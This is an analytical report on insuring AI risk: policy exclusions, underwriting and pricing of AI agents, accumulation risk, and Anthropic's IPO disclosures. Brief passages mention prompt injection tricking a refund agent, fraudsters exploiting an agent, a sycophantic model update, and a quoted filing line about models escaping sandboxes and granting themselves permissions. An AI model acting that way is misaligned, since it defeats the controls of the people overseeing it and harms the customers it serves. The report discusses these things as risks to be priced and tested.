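A general liability policy wouldn't reimburse the bank for wrong refunds, even without an AI exclusion. It covers injury, property damage and certain wrongs such as defamation, not the bank's own financial losses. The bank would have to claim against the vendor, which would then claim on its own professional liability policy.

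Silent AI coverage is cover under a policy that neither explicitly includes nor explicitly excludes AI. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk is silent, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The figure leaves out risks that no policy covers, so it doesn't mean insurers will pay for 90 per cent of AI losses. The estimate can only be rough, because cover that policies don't mention is hard to measure.

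Insurers worry about policies that don't mention AI because they may owe money for a risk they never priced. AI can also multiply an ordinary mistake. Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight* points out that a bad chatbot answer may reach thousands of customers instead of the one who would get an employee's bad email.

Insurers worry even more about accumulation risk, the danger that one cause produces losses under many policies at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers with AI agents, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of a $1 million claim. The insurer expects 10 claims a year, costing $10 million. If the agents fail independently, it will almost never see more than 25 claims in a year. If they all run on one model and fail together, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Aicentral's *The coverage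 gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at a single company, but that a fault spreading through a widely used model is a different problem.

Insurers faced a similar problem with "silent cyber", meaning hacking losses under policies that didn't mention hacking. If any policy paid for these losses, it was often general liability. Insurers then excluded them and sold cyber insurance separately. They are responding to AI in the same way, except that businesses could already buy a separate cyber policy when the cyber exclusions arrived. A few insurers now sell policies that expressly cover AI, but Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, found no such stand-alone product for its market from state-licensed insurers.

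### Verisk's three forms

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording that most US commercial insurers use. It is unrelated to the ISO that publishes ISO/IEC 42001. After insurers asked for a way to deal with generative AI, Verisk wrote optional endorsements for use from January 2026, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by Big "I", a trade association of American insurance agents. Three of the endorsements apply to general liability insurance, and PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces their wording.

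| Form | Policy section it changes | What it removes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations (goods already sold and work already finished) | Bodily injury and property damage |

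All three define generative AI as a machine-learning system that has learned from data and can "create content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video and code. Verisk based the definition on those of government bodies and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state insurance regulators. It covers systems the company rents as well as those it built. It doesn't obviously include software that only sorts or predicts, such as a fraud-scoring tool, unless a score counts as a "response". aicentral reads it as covering automated decision-making tools, which seems like a stretch.

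PropertyCasualty360 says the forms clarify that general liability was never meant to cover generative AI, but also that attaching one will generally reduce coverage. These claims can't both be wholly right, because the new form would not reduce coverage if the old policy already excluded these losses. Policyholders' lawyers use this point to argue that older policies without the exclusion do cover AI. Many general liability policies pay according to when the injury happened, so a company sued in 2027 over a 2024 injury would look to its 2024 policy.

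### How far "arising out of" reaches

The most important words in the Verisk forms are "arising out of". Under the broadest form, Rosanes writes, a connection to AI triggers the exclusion, regardless of how much of the work AI did. If a contractor uses AI for only one estimate and that estimate contributes to a later accident, the exclusion could apply to the whole claim. The broker Gallagher gives the example of an error in an AI-assisted construction drawing that leads to a structural failure. Even if the project's staff had checked and approved the drawing, the insurer could argue that the loss arose out of generative AI.

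Some exclusions are narrower and apply only to claims "for" a stated kind of loss, according to Hunton's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Others are broader than Verisk's, such as the insurer Hamilton's exclusion of claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI.

Courts may read AI exclusions more narrowly than insurers hope. Lawyers for policyholders make three main arguments in Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*. First, courts generally interpret exclusions narrowly and against the insurer. Second, an insurer that must defend one part of a lawsuit generally has to defend all of it, so it may still have to pay for the defence when a suit mixes AI and human failures. Third, an exclusion can't be so broad that it "swallows" the cover the customer bought. A company that uses AI in marketing, hiring and customer service could argue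 that almost any claim against it has some link to AI, so a broad exclusion would leave it with little cover.

The third argument is the least certain. Hunton notes that in 2023 a federal court in Florida set a demanding standard for it in a case about a company that transports horses by air. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Carrier Management that there is no leading case on an AI exclusion, so none of the arguments has yet been tested in one.

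### Berkley's broader exclusion

The insurer W. R. Berkley has written what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors' and officers', professional liability and fiduciary policies. (Fiduciary policies cover people who manage money for others, such as a pension plan's trustees.) The exclusion differs from Verisk's forms in three ways.

First, Berkley's definition covers far more than generative AI. It includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions that can affect "physical or virtual environments", wording very close to the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system. Most duties under the Act apply only to certain uses, which limits the harm a wide definition can do. In Berkley's exclusion, the definition alone determines which claims the insurer can refuse, and it could include fraud-detection software that banks have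 run for years.

Second, it applies to AI use "by any person or entity", so it can apply even if the policyholder never used AI. The exclusion also covers a failure to identify AI content made by somebody else. If a fraudster used a deepfake video of the bank's finance director to get a payment approved, and shareholders sued the directors for having weak checks, Berkley could refuse the claim.

Third, it applies to how a company manages and describes its AI. Lathrop GPM, McMullin's law firm, lists inadequate AI governance, training or controls, statements by chatbots, and disclosures about AI strategy among the subjects of absolute exclusions. A company could therefore lose cover for a lawsuit over what it told investors about AI, even if the AI worked properly.

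### Three claims tested against the wording

**A defamatory chatbot answer.** The bank's chatbot falsely tells a customer that a local builder has a fraud conviction. The builder loses contracts and sues the bank. General liability normally covers defamation under Coverage B, but CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 both remove that coverage here, because a chatbot's text is plainly generated content. CG 35 08 makes no difference, since it applies only to bodily injury and property damage. The bank's best hope is that the builder also complains that staff ignored his letters asking for a correction. The bank could then argue that this part of the case is about human neglect, so the insurer must defend the whole lawsuit. The insurer would reply that the neglect also arose out of AI, because the letters were about a chatbot's statement.

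Such claims can be large. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google. The company says it lost $25 million in sales in 2024 because Google's AI search summaries included a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing it.

**An injury from a robot without generative software.** A robot that moves cash boxes in the bank's vault hits a visiting engineer. Its software recognises obstacles and chooses a route. CG 40 47 shouldn't apply because the robot creates no content, so the bank's general liability insurer should pay. The insurer could argue that a steering command is a "response", but the form's examples (text, images, audio, video and code) are all kinds of content. The insurer would have a better case if the robot's manufacturer had used an AI coding assistant to write the faulty part of the program, because the injury would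 then arguably arise out of code produced by generative AI.

Berkley's definition includes the robot because the robot's decisions affect a physical environment. But Berkley wrote that exclusion for other policies, so it wouldn't let the general liability insurer refuse to pay for the engineer's injuries. It would matter if shareholders sued the bank's directors over the robot. If an insurer added the same exclusion to the bank's general liability policy, the bank would have to pay for the injury itself.

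If the refund agent sent several thousand customers' records to the wrong people, the bank would turn first to its cyber policy, which the Verisk forms don't change. CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 would exclude privacy claims from its general liability policy, but an older exclusion for data losses may already do so. Hunton thinks policyholders should worry more about such older exclusions than about the new AI ones, since few insurers have started using the latter.

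Under the cyber policy, coverage could depend on what caused the leak. If a hidden instruction in a customer's message tricked the agent, the insurer might rely on one of the newer exclusions for model manipulation that National Law Review mentions. If the agent made the mistake by itself, the insurer might say that nobody broke in, because the agent used access the bank had given it. The vendor's professional liability policy could also pay, since such policies for technology companies can cover software failures, according to Fenwick, but it wouldn't pay with Berkley's exclusion attached.

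| Claim | Policy that would normally pay | Effect of Verisk's forms | Effect of Berkley's exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamatory answer | General liability, Coverage B | CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 remove it | None on general liability; blocks a claim under professional liability |
| Robot injury | General liability, Coverage A | Probably none, unless generative AI wrote the code | None on general liability; blocks a related suit against directors |
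| Data leak | Cyber; the vendor's professional liability | None on either; remove any privacy cover left in general liability | Blocks the vendor's professional liability claim |

The bank can read any AI exclusion in the same order:

1. Find the policy and the layer it applies to, and check the form number and edition date. A familiar title can hide an insurer's own wording.
2. Read the definition of AI and list which of the bank's systems it covers.
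3. Find the words that link the AI to the loss, such as "for", "arising out of" or "in any way involving".
4. Look for exceptions that restore cover.

Jones Day (2026) advises companies to ask their insurer to delete the exclusion at renewal. If the insurer refuses, they can ask it to replace vague linking phrases and add an exception for incidental use of AI. A company that uses AI to edit its letters, for example, has a good argument for that exception.

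### Filed, in force and attached

Reports on the number of AI exclusions often confuse three stages. An insurer files a form with a state regulator, the form takes effect in that state, and the insurer attaches it to a customer's policy. The customer loses cover only at the third stage.

Trades Coverage reviewed state filings up to 31 July 2026 and, according to Rosanes, found 4,078 state-level records in 49 states and the District of Columbia, of which 2,369 were in force. Hunton describes the 2,369 as exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies. The review's figures don't support that description, because insurers had filed all 4,078, including 1,709 that weren't yet in force. The records also include other types of insurance, such as umbrella policies (which add cover above a main policy) and professional liability.

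Even the smaller number doesn't count policies. An insurer that files one form in 40 states presumably produces 40 records, whether it attaches the form to 100,000 policies or none. The headline of Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, goes further than the evidence beneath it, which consists of these records and a list of five large insurers that had filed exclusions by April. ("CGL" is commercial general liability.)

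Insurers have good reasons to file forms they may never use. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that underwriters apply case by case. American International Group (AIG) says it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically, and it told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its AI exclusions immediately.

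Nobody seems to have counted the policies that carry an AI exclusion. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice-president who helped write the forms, told Carrier Management that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. In 2025 George Lewin-Smith, whose company Testudo sells AI cover, predicted that 95 per cent of insurers would use the exclusions immediately. That looks wrong so far, since *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) still described a split market with no clear standard in September 2026. The filings also omit insurers outside the state-licensed market, some of which were using AI exclusions before Verisk's forms took effect.

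State regulators have done little to slow the filings. The data firm Insuraviews analysed more than 40,000 insurance forms filed between 1 January and 21 April 2026. Regulators had approved over 41 per cent of the AI exclusions among them and rejected less than 1 per cent. The rejections were mostly for problems such as overly broad wording or a missing definition. The remaining exclusions were presumably still awaiting a decision.

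About 40 per cent of those AI exclusions were for umbrella and similar extra layers of cover, so a company that checks only its main policy can miss them. If the bank has $2 million of general liability cover and a $25 million umbrella policy with an AI exclusion, and the builder wins $10 million, the main insurer pays $2 million and the bank pays the other $8 million.

### The argument between insurers and brokers

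Lam defends exclusions as a way to keep insurance available. If an insurer can't exclude a risk it doesn't understand, it might refuse to insure the customer at all. The bank would then lose cover for wet floors and falling signs as well as for its chatbot.

Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, opposes AI exclusions. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs its broking business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" that would increase uncertainty and disputes. He said Marsh would recommend that clients look elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions, Hindustan Times reports. The threat carries some weight because Marsh is so large, but Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in more cover being available.

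Studer's main argument is that in many losses AI is only a new version of an old risk and will be "impossible to unbundle" from everything else that led to the harm, according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. The construction drawing is a good example, since an engineer, a reviewer and an AI tool all contributed to the error. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, added that there had been very few claims so far.

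AI-related lawsuits rose 137 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to a Gallagher study based on Testudo's data. But McMullin says most involve issues such as intellectual property, privacy, discrimination and statements to investors. Few involve the bodily injury and property damage that CG 40 47 excludes, so insurers are excluding those harms largely out of caution.

Marsh has the better argument about Verisk's wording. The insurers' strongest concern is one model failing at thousands of customers at once, and an exclusion that also applies to one contractor's estimate is far broader than that concern requires. A narrower clause is possible. Chubb covers some AI risks but excludes "widespread" incidents in which one model's failure affects many clients, according to a second-hand account from Marketing AI Institute. Such a clause would leave the builder's defamation claim covered while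 protecting the insurer from the $1 billion year.

The two sides are closer on AI agents. Studer accepts that agents and autonomous decisions may create "genuinely novel exposures", and Verisk is considering a separate optional exclusion for agents. The refund agent runs on a language model, so it already falls under the definition of generative AI. A separate exclusion would mainly help an insurer willing to cover a chatbot's answers but not an agent's payments. Verisk also planned generative AI exclusions for small-business and farm policies, according to its *2025 Year in Review*.

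### Whether an exclusion makes anyone safer

In theory, an exclusion should make a company more careful. Insurance creates moral hazard, because someone who doesn't bear a loss has less reason to prevent it. Suppose the bank's chatbot causes $400,000 of defamation claims in an average year, and checks costing $100,000 would halve them. The checks would save the bank $200,000 if the insurer excluded the claims, but nothing if the bank had full insurance at a fixed premium.

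This works only if the bank knows about the exclusion, because a company that believes it is insured has no new reason to test its chatbot. Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies data to underwriters, told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that many companies have lost AI cover without realising it. She has a product to sell, but InsuranceNewsNet's *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* also describes losses moving back to companies "often without anyone formally deciding that it should".

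A blanket exclusion also treats careful and careless companies alike. In Gallagher's example, the contractor has no cover even if it checks the drawing. The insurer has no reason to ask about AI controls, because it won't pay when they fail. Underwriters who do cover AI have begun to ask for evidence of staff training, acceptable-use policies and human review, according to Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan. Even a questionnaire gives the bank a reason to write an acceptable-use policy, if only to get a better price.

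Exclusions may also encourage companies to keep quiet about safety problems. David Sacks, an investor on a White House task force on AI, suggested that if a safety problem was reported internally under a voluntary industry agreement, an insurer could sometimes use it to deny executives liability cover. He meant this to give the agreement some force. Executives might respond by fixing the problem or by making sure nobody recorded it.

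An AI exclusion in the bank's policies makes almost no difference to frontier catastrophic risk. If a stranger used the underlying model to make a pathogen, the victims would have little reason to sue the bank, so its insurer would be unlikely to face a claim even without the exclusion. The frontier developer's own insurance matters more for this risk.

Insuraviews expects some AI exclusions to be blanket and others to restore cover for AI use that a company has disclosed and an outsider can audit. The second kind would give the bank a financial reason to log what its agent does and let an outsider check the logs.

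## Underwriting AI risk

More than 60 insurance groups have filed AI exclusions, according to *Viewpoint* (Phillips, 2026), an opinion article on cyber insurance. Only a few insurers offer policies that expressly cover AI, known as affirmative AI coverage. To price such a policy, they have to estimate how often a customer's AI system will fail and how much each failure will cost.

### The policies on sale

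The German reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million, Hindustan Times reports. AIUC's policies have the same maximum and require the controls in AIUC-1. The British company Testudo and the Canadian company Armilla also specialise in AI cover. Like AIUC, both work with insurers at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share risks.

An insurer can add AI cover to an existing policy, such as a cyber policy, often with a sub-limit (a lower cap for one type of loss). It can also sell a stand-alone policy for AI failures, which typically covers false answers, data leaks, copyright infringement and damage to reputation. Trout and colleagues describe the current products as expensive, in short supply and often narrow, and estimate that the largest companies will need limits 10 to 100 times higher.

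Buyers need to compare exclusions as closely as limits. To limit accumulation risk, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, including its false answers. A policy could therefore cover "hallucinations" in one clause and exclude most of them in another. Under such a policy, if an AI refund agent invented a refund rule, the insurer would pay only if the error came from the vendor's own software or instructions.

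### What the underwriter asks

Suppose the vendor of the refund agent applies for a policy with a $2 million limit. The underwriter starts with a questionnaire. Besides the usual questions about revenue and industry, Trout and colleagues suggest asking whether the agent deals with customers, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, and how often a person checks its work. They think some of the most useful questions are about staff, including who manages AI risk, what authority that person has, and whether they can explain the agent's main safeguards.

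One test of such knowledge is the "rule of two", which says an agent should do at most two of three risky things: read input from people it can't trust, see private data, and communicate externally or make important changes. The refund agent does all three, because it reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds. A competent manager would admit this and explain what limits the damage, such as a payment program that checks each refund.

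Applicants often answer questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, and underwriters may be too optimistic about how well applicants manage AI risk. In a survey of members of the Lloyd's Market Association, nearly half thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents. Insurers may have picked better-run companies than those Deloitte surveyed, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap.

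The underwriter can check an applicant's answers against access settings, incident logs and pre-launch test results. A certificate shortens this work but doesn't replace it. A certified agent that trades shares for a broker is a much greater risk than one that summarises documents for a law firm, even if both run on the same model with the same safeguards.

### Testing the agent

Insurers often base AI policies on simulations of how likely the system is to make errors, which Hindustan Times calls a "de facto audit". Trout and colleagues distinguish four kinds of test.

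| Test | What the tester does | What the underwriter learns |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Runs a standard set of tasks | How the system compares with others |
| Performance evaluation | Simulates the agent's normal work | How often it fails |
| Red teaming | Tries to make the agent misbehave | How bad a failure could be |
| Chaos testing | Introduces faults into a complex system, such as a team of agents | Whether one error spreads |

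Insurers usually price a risk from past claims. For AI, those claims may come from systems that customers have since replaced, and an industry average would hide large differences between agents built on the same model. Tests measure the agent that the vendor wants to insure, but testers have to guess what customers will do and will miss some of it.

### Working out a price

Trout and colleagues give a simplified formula:

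Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of a failure, probability is the chance of failure in one interaction, and exposure is the number of interactions. The other factors adjust for the agent's design, its industry and the chance that many customers suffer losses together.

In an invented example, the refund agent handles a million interactions a year, fails in 0.05 per cent of them and loses $200 per failure. That makes 500 failures and an expected annual loss of $100,000. The underwriter multiplies this by 0.9 because a payment program checks refunds, by 1.2 because the agent works in banking, and by 1.25 for accumulation, which gives $135,000. With a 20 per cent margin, the premium is 135,000 ÷ 0.8, or $168,750. The formula has no separate term for the insurer's costs, so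 the margin must cover staff and testing as well as profit.

The insurer would expect to pay out 59 per cent of this premium for ordinary failures. Insurers typically aim for 40 to 60 per cent, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). Trout is also the lead author of the insurance plan that contains the formula.

A small test gives an imprecise estimate of the failure rate, so a premium based on it can bear little relation to the expected loss. If a tester simulates 2,000 conversations and finds one failure, the best estimate is 0.05 per cent, but the true rate could be as high as about 0.24 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The expected loss would then be about $474,000, far more than the premium. With 100,000 conversations and 50 failures, the likely range for the expected loss narrows to between $74,000 and $132,000.

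The vendor might reasonably decline this policy, since it would pay $168,750 to recover about $100,000 of small, predictable losses. Insurance is worth more against a rare, large loss. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance each year that fraudsters make the agent pay out $2 million in one night. That adds only $20,000 to the expected annual loss, but the payout could bankrupt a small vendor. Red teaming might find the weakness that makes such fraud possible, which a performance evaluation would probably miss.

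If the payment program stopped all refunds after $250,000 in a day, the same risk would add $2,500 instead of $20,000. The underwriter could then offer a discount for the daily cap and set the deductible high enough that the vendor pays for everyday errors.

Premium discounts can give customers a reason to add controls. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers offer up to 25 per cent off for excellent security, and that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 per cent after engineering inspections. A 25 per cent discount on the refund agent's premium would save about $42,000 a year. A control that cost less than that would pay for itself even if it never prevented a loss.

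### Conditions, monitoring and claims

An agent can change a great deal during a one-year policy. If the refund agent's traffic grows to three million interactions, the expected loss triples while the premium stays the same. Trout and colleagues propose charging by use, much as some car insurers use devices that record how people drive. The model provider already knows how many requests the vendor sends, which version of the model the vendor uses and whether the vendor has switched off the content filters, and it could share this information with the insurer. The vendor would presumably have to agree, and the provider would be supplying evidence for claims in which its own model might be at fault.

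Until such arrangements exist, Trout and colleagues recommend new tests about every quarter and a full audit every year. Auditors would give the vendor time to fix any faults, then return. A vendor that didn't fix them would pay more or lose its cover at renewal. The insurer can also refuse a claim if the vendor broke the policy's terms, for example by switching off the payment check it had promised to keep.

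After a cyberattack, a company can call its insurer's hotline, and the insurer sends lawyers, investigators and public-relations staff from an approved list. An AI failure, such as an agent paying wrong refunds on a Saturday night, also requires someone who can stop the agent or return it to an earlier version. Trout and colleagues describe this service as still at an early stage.

A claims adjuster then has to establish the cause. If the policy excludes failures of the underlying model, the adjuster might run the same prompts on that model without the vendor's software and check which documents the agent retrieved. This may be inconclusive, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt and the provider may have withdrawn the version involved. Without logs, the adjuster has little evidence beyond the vendor's own account. Requiring logs before selling the policy is therefore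 one of the most useful things an insurer can do, and the logs would also help the vendor find the fault.

### One faulty update and 500 claims

Suppose the insurer sells the same policy, with a $2 million limit, to 500 vendors whose agents all use one model. The model's developer releases a faulty update, and every vendor's losses reach the limit before anyone notices. The insurer owes $1 billion, nearly 12 times the roughly $84 million it collects in premiums each year.

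If such an event has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, its expected cost is $10 million a year, or $20,000 per policy. The $27,000 accumulation loading in the example covers this, but not the cost of capital. The insurer must also have about $900 million available beyond its premiums to pay claims if the update fails. If investors want 8 per cent a year for putting that money at risk, the cost is $72 million a year, or $144,000 per policy. The insurer would have to nearly double its price, offer lower limits, exclude the event or pay a reinsurer to take the risk. The reinsurer would need capital too.

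Insurers now rely on low limits and exclusions, which Trout and colleagues call blunt but effective.

In practice, not every vendor would lose its full limit. Model developers run several families of models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build applications keep a backup from another developer. A backup helps if a model stops working, but it may not help if the model keeps giving plausible wrong answers, because nobody sees a reason to switch. In 2025, GPT-4o kept running normally throughout the week between an OpenAI update that made it more agreeable and the reversal of that update, which came after many people found the model sycophantic.

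Other shared causes could produce many claims at once. Three cloud companies provide about 60 per cent of the computing, storage and networking that agents depend on. A flaw that could leak customer data affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. A single court ruling could make thousands of companies liable. Agents from different companies could react to one another, as trading programs have done in sudden market crashes.

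Trout and colleagues estimate that no more than 50 people worldwide work full-time studying failures among groups of agents. They also say that nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on the same few suppliers. An insurer could start tracking this by asking each customer which model, cloud and payment services it uses.

### When insurance lowers harm

Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers prevent harm rather than only pay for it. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the optimistic case in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). As Trout reports, they compare insurers to regulators, because both estimate harm and decide which precautions are worthwhile, and to courts, because both examine claims and work out who caused what. An insurer can charge careless customers more, inspect them, insist on precautions or refuse to pay. Once it has sold a policy, it saves money on every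 claim it prevents.

Anaesthesia is an encouraging example. American malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists pooled confidential claims data to learn what was going wrong, then published better practices. Doctors who adopted them paid 15 to 25 per cent less in premiums. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, according to Trout and colleagues. Other improvements in medicine also contributed, but many observers consider the project a major cause.

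Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made the sceptical case in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). By Trout's account, the sceptics point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, failed to cooperate with one another or encouraged box-ticking. Some insurers helped customers hide information to avoid liability, which reduces claims without making anyone safer. Abraham and Schwarcz also argue that a deductible shouldn't count as one of insurance's safety tools, since it is the uninsured part of the loss. Trout grants that they have a point but replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour a great deal. Both sides accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm, and the sceptics agree that specialist insurers can be good at it.

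Trout proposes a two-step test for predicting when insurance will reduce harm. Because insurance creates moral hazard, it can do so only if companies were already taking too little care, and for a reason that insurers can correct. The best-known reason companies take too little care is that they can't lose more than they own.

Suppose a vendor with $5 million in assets has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $50 million of harm to other people. Its expected loss is only $50,000 a year, because it would go bankrupt after paying the first $5 million. A control that costs $200,000 a year and halves the risk would save the vendor $25,000, so it has no financial reason to buy the control. With full insurance, it would pay a premium of at least $500,000, and the control would save it about $250,000 if the insurer adjusted the price. But the vendor wouldn't choose to buy that insurance, so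 a government would have to require it, or a customer such as a bank could make it a condition of the contract.

Trout lists other reasons companies take too little care, including competition, overconfident founders and the hope of a government bailout. He finds that insurers have less to correct when harm is small and frequent or falls on a company's own customers, who can often take their business elsewhere. The refund agent's everyday errors fit both descriptions.

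Trout also asks whether insurers would make the effort. He expects the best results when an insurer has a few large business customers, when the law is clear about who is liable, and when the insurer is a specialist or a mutual (owned by its policyholders). He expects worse results when technology changes quickly, harm takes decades to appear or criminals cause the losses. People in the industry told him that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention.

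Pollution insurance broadly fits this pattern. In the studies Trout cites, insurance for frequent, minor pollution sometimes increased it or at best reduced it slightly, while insurance for oil spills and leaking storage tanks appeared to reduce harm.

If the framework is right, current AI policies mostly cover the losses that insurers can do least to prevent, with limits well below the level at which insurers watch most closely. Trout works for AIUC, which didn't fund the paper. His preference for specialist insurers suits his employer, but his doubts about small, frequent losses don't, because AIUC sells cover for them. He uses the framework to argue for compulsory catastrophe insurance for frontier developers.

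### What cyber insurers achieved

Cyber insurance is probably the best available guide to how AI insurance will work. Insurers have sold it for decades and now often require buyers to have specific security controls, such as multi-factor authentication.

Trout and colleagues used American regulators' data from 2018 to 2024 to compare loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, among the 20 largest cyber insurance groups. The gap between the quarter of groups with the lowest ratios and the quarter with the highest grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. The researchers conclude that the best insurers chose customers more carefully and helped them prevent losses.

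This is weak evidence about security. Sorting insurers by their results would produce a gap by luck even if all 20 were equally skilled, and a few very large claims would widen it in a bad year. An insurer that charged twice as much for the same customers would also halve its loss ratio without making anyone safer. Corvus and Beazley, which combine insurance with security services, also report low ratios. That is somewhat better evidence, because it groups insurers by the services they offer rather than by their results, but they too may simply have safer customers.

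A survey of German businesses measured cyber losses directly and found that over four years they rose by about 70 per cent among insured companies and by 250 per cent across the economy. Insurers' security demands may explain part of the difference, but companies that care about security may also be more likely to buy insurance. Insurers could also have turned away the riskiest applicants, which would slow the growth of insured losses even if no company improved its security.

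Insurers can price risk well without improving security. In 2017 the WannaCry attack cost insurers about $60 million and NotPetya about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 per cent of their premiums that year. Trout takes this as a sign that they priced the risk well. But much of NotPetya's cost, including a $1.4 billion claim by the drug company Merck, fell on property policies, which that figure excludes.

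The most worrying evidence comes from a 2025 paper by Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff on the lessons of cybersecurity for AI. Trout reports that they found insurers help companies reduce liability after an attack by hiring lawyers who bury damaging information. This may save the insurer money in court, but it keeps other companies from learning how the attack happened. An AI insurer could do the same with a report on why an agent failed. Trout and colleagues accept that this happens in cyber insurance and call for laws that require companies to disclose serious incidents.

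Schwarcz and Wolff also expect insurers to struggle to price the risk of an individual AI company. Insurers would have to rely on crude signs such as its size and industry, so a vendor with a daily refund cap might pay the same premium as one without. Trout replies that insurers can require a control without knowing exactly how much it reduces risk, as they did with multi-factor authentication, and that even a crude premium discourages risky activity. His reply works better for a refund cap, which an outsider can easily check, than for the model's judgement, which an insurer would have to test repeatedly.

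Some of the pessimism about cyber insurance may not carry over to AI. Insurance can encourage ransomware because criminals may target insured companies, expecting them to pay. The refund agent can make mistakes without a criminal being involved, so insurers might do better with those losses than with fraud.

Insurers may also have less influence than their requirements suggest. Insurance covers only 28 per cent of the losses in the average breach at an insured business, according to Trout and colleagues. They also believe that competition for customers delayed stricter security requirements, and that insurers would have reduced the damage from ransomware by requiring multi-factor authentication earlier. AI insurers could make the same mistake. If one insurer refuses to cover the refund agent without a daily cap, the vendor can apply to another that doesn't ask about it.

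## Insuring a frontier developer against catastrophe

Most AI policies on sale cover companies that use AI. A frontier developer is harder to insure, because one of its models can run inside thousands of other companies' products and could help a stranger commit a crime. Anthropic had to describe its own insurance position when it applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

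A company going public in the United States must first file a registration statement that describes its business and risks. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Anthropic warns that its insurance may not be enough for claims over misuse of its models, the models' own behaviour or their use in high-risk settings. It says that covering the harm from a catastrophic incident may be beyond the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate". National Law Review quotes this passage and another in which Anthropic says it may be unable to buy some AI cover "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all".

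Lawyers write these warnings partly to protect a company from shareholders who might later complain that they weren't told, so the lists tend to include every conceivable risk. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common. The word "may" also leaves open whether Anthropic asked insurers for catastrophe cover and how they responded.

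The filing gives insurers reasons to be careful. Hunton quotes a passage about models "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions, granting themselves permissions they had not been given". Some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Anthropic concedes that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior", so an insurer could argue that a black-box exclusion applies to nearly everything Anthropic sells.

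The filing also discloses uncapped indemnities and rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). An indemnity is a promise to pay somebody else's losses. Suppose a developer promises to indemnify the refund agent's vendor against copyright claims, and a court orders the vendor to pay an author $20 million. The developer would owe the full amount unless the indemnity were capped at, say, $5 million, in which case the vendor would have to pay the other $15 million. Customers like uncapped indemnities, but these are hard to insure because nobody can tell the insurer how much the developer might owe.

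The best evidence of how Anthropic's insurance works in practice comes from a lawsuit by authors who sued the company for using their books to train its models. Anthropic agreed to pay them $1.5 billion plus interest. It paid $300 million in 2025 and still owed $1.2 billion at the end of June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. A court approved the settlement in July. Music publishers, Canadian news publishers and some authors who rejected the settlement have their own cases pending.

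Sellers reports that insurance didn't fully pay for Anthropic's settlement, so insurers may have paid part of it or none. The settlement wasn't too large for the industry to insure, since Merck's claim after the NotPetya cyberattack was almost as large. The limit or wording of Anthropic's policies is a more likely explanation. If an ordinary legal claim can exceed a frontier developer's insurance, a catastrophe could too.

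### OpenAI's cover and self-insurance

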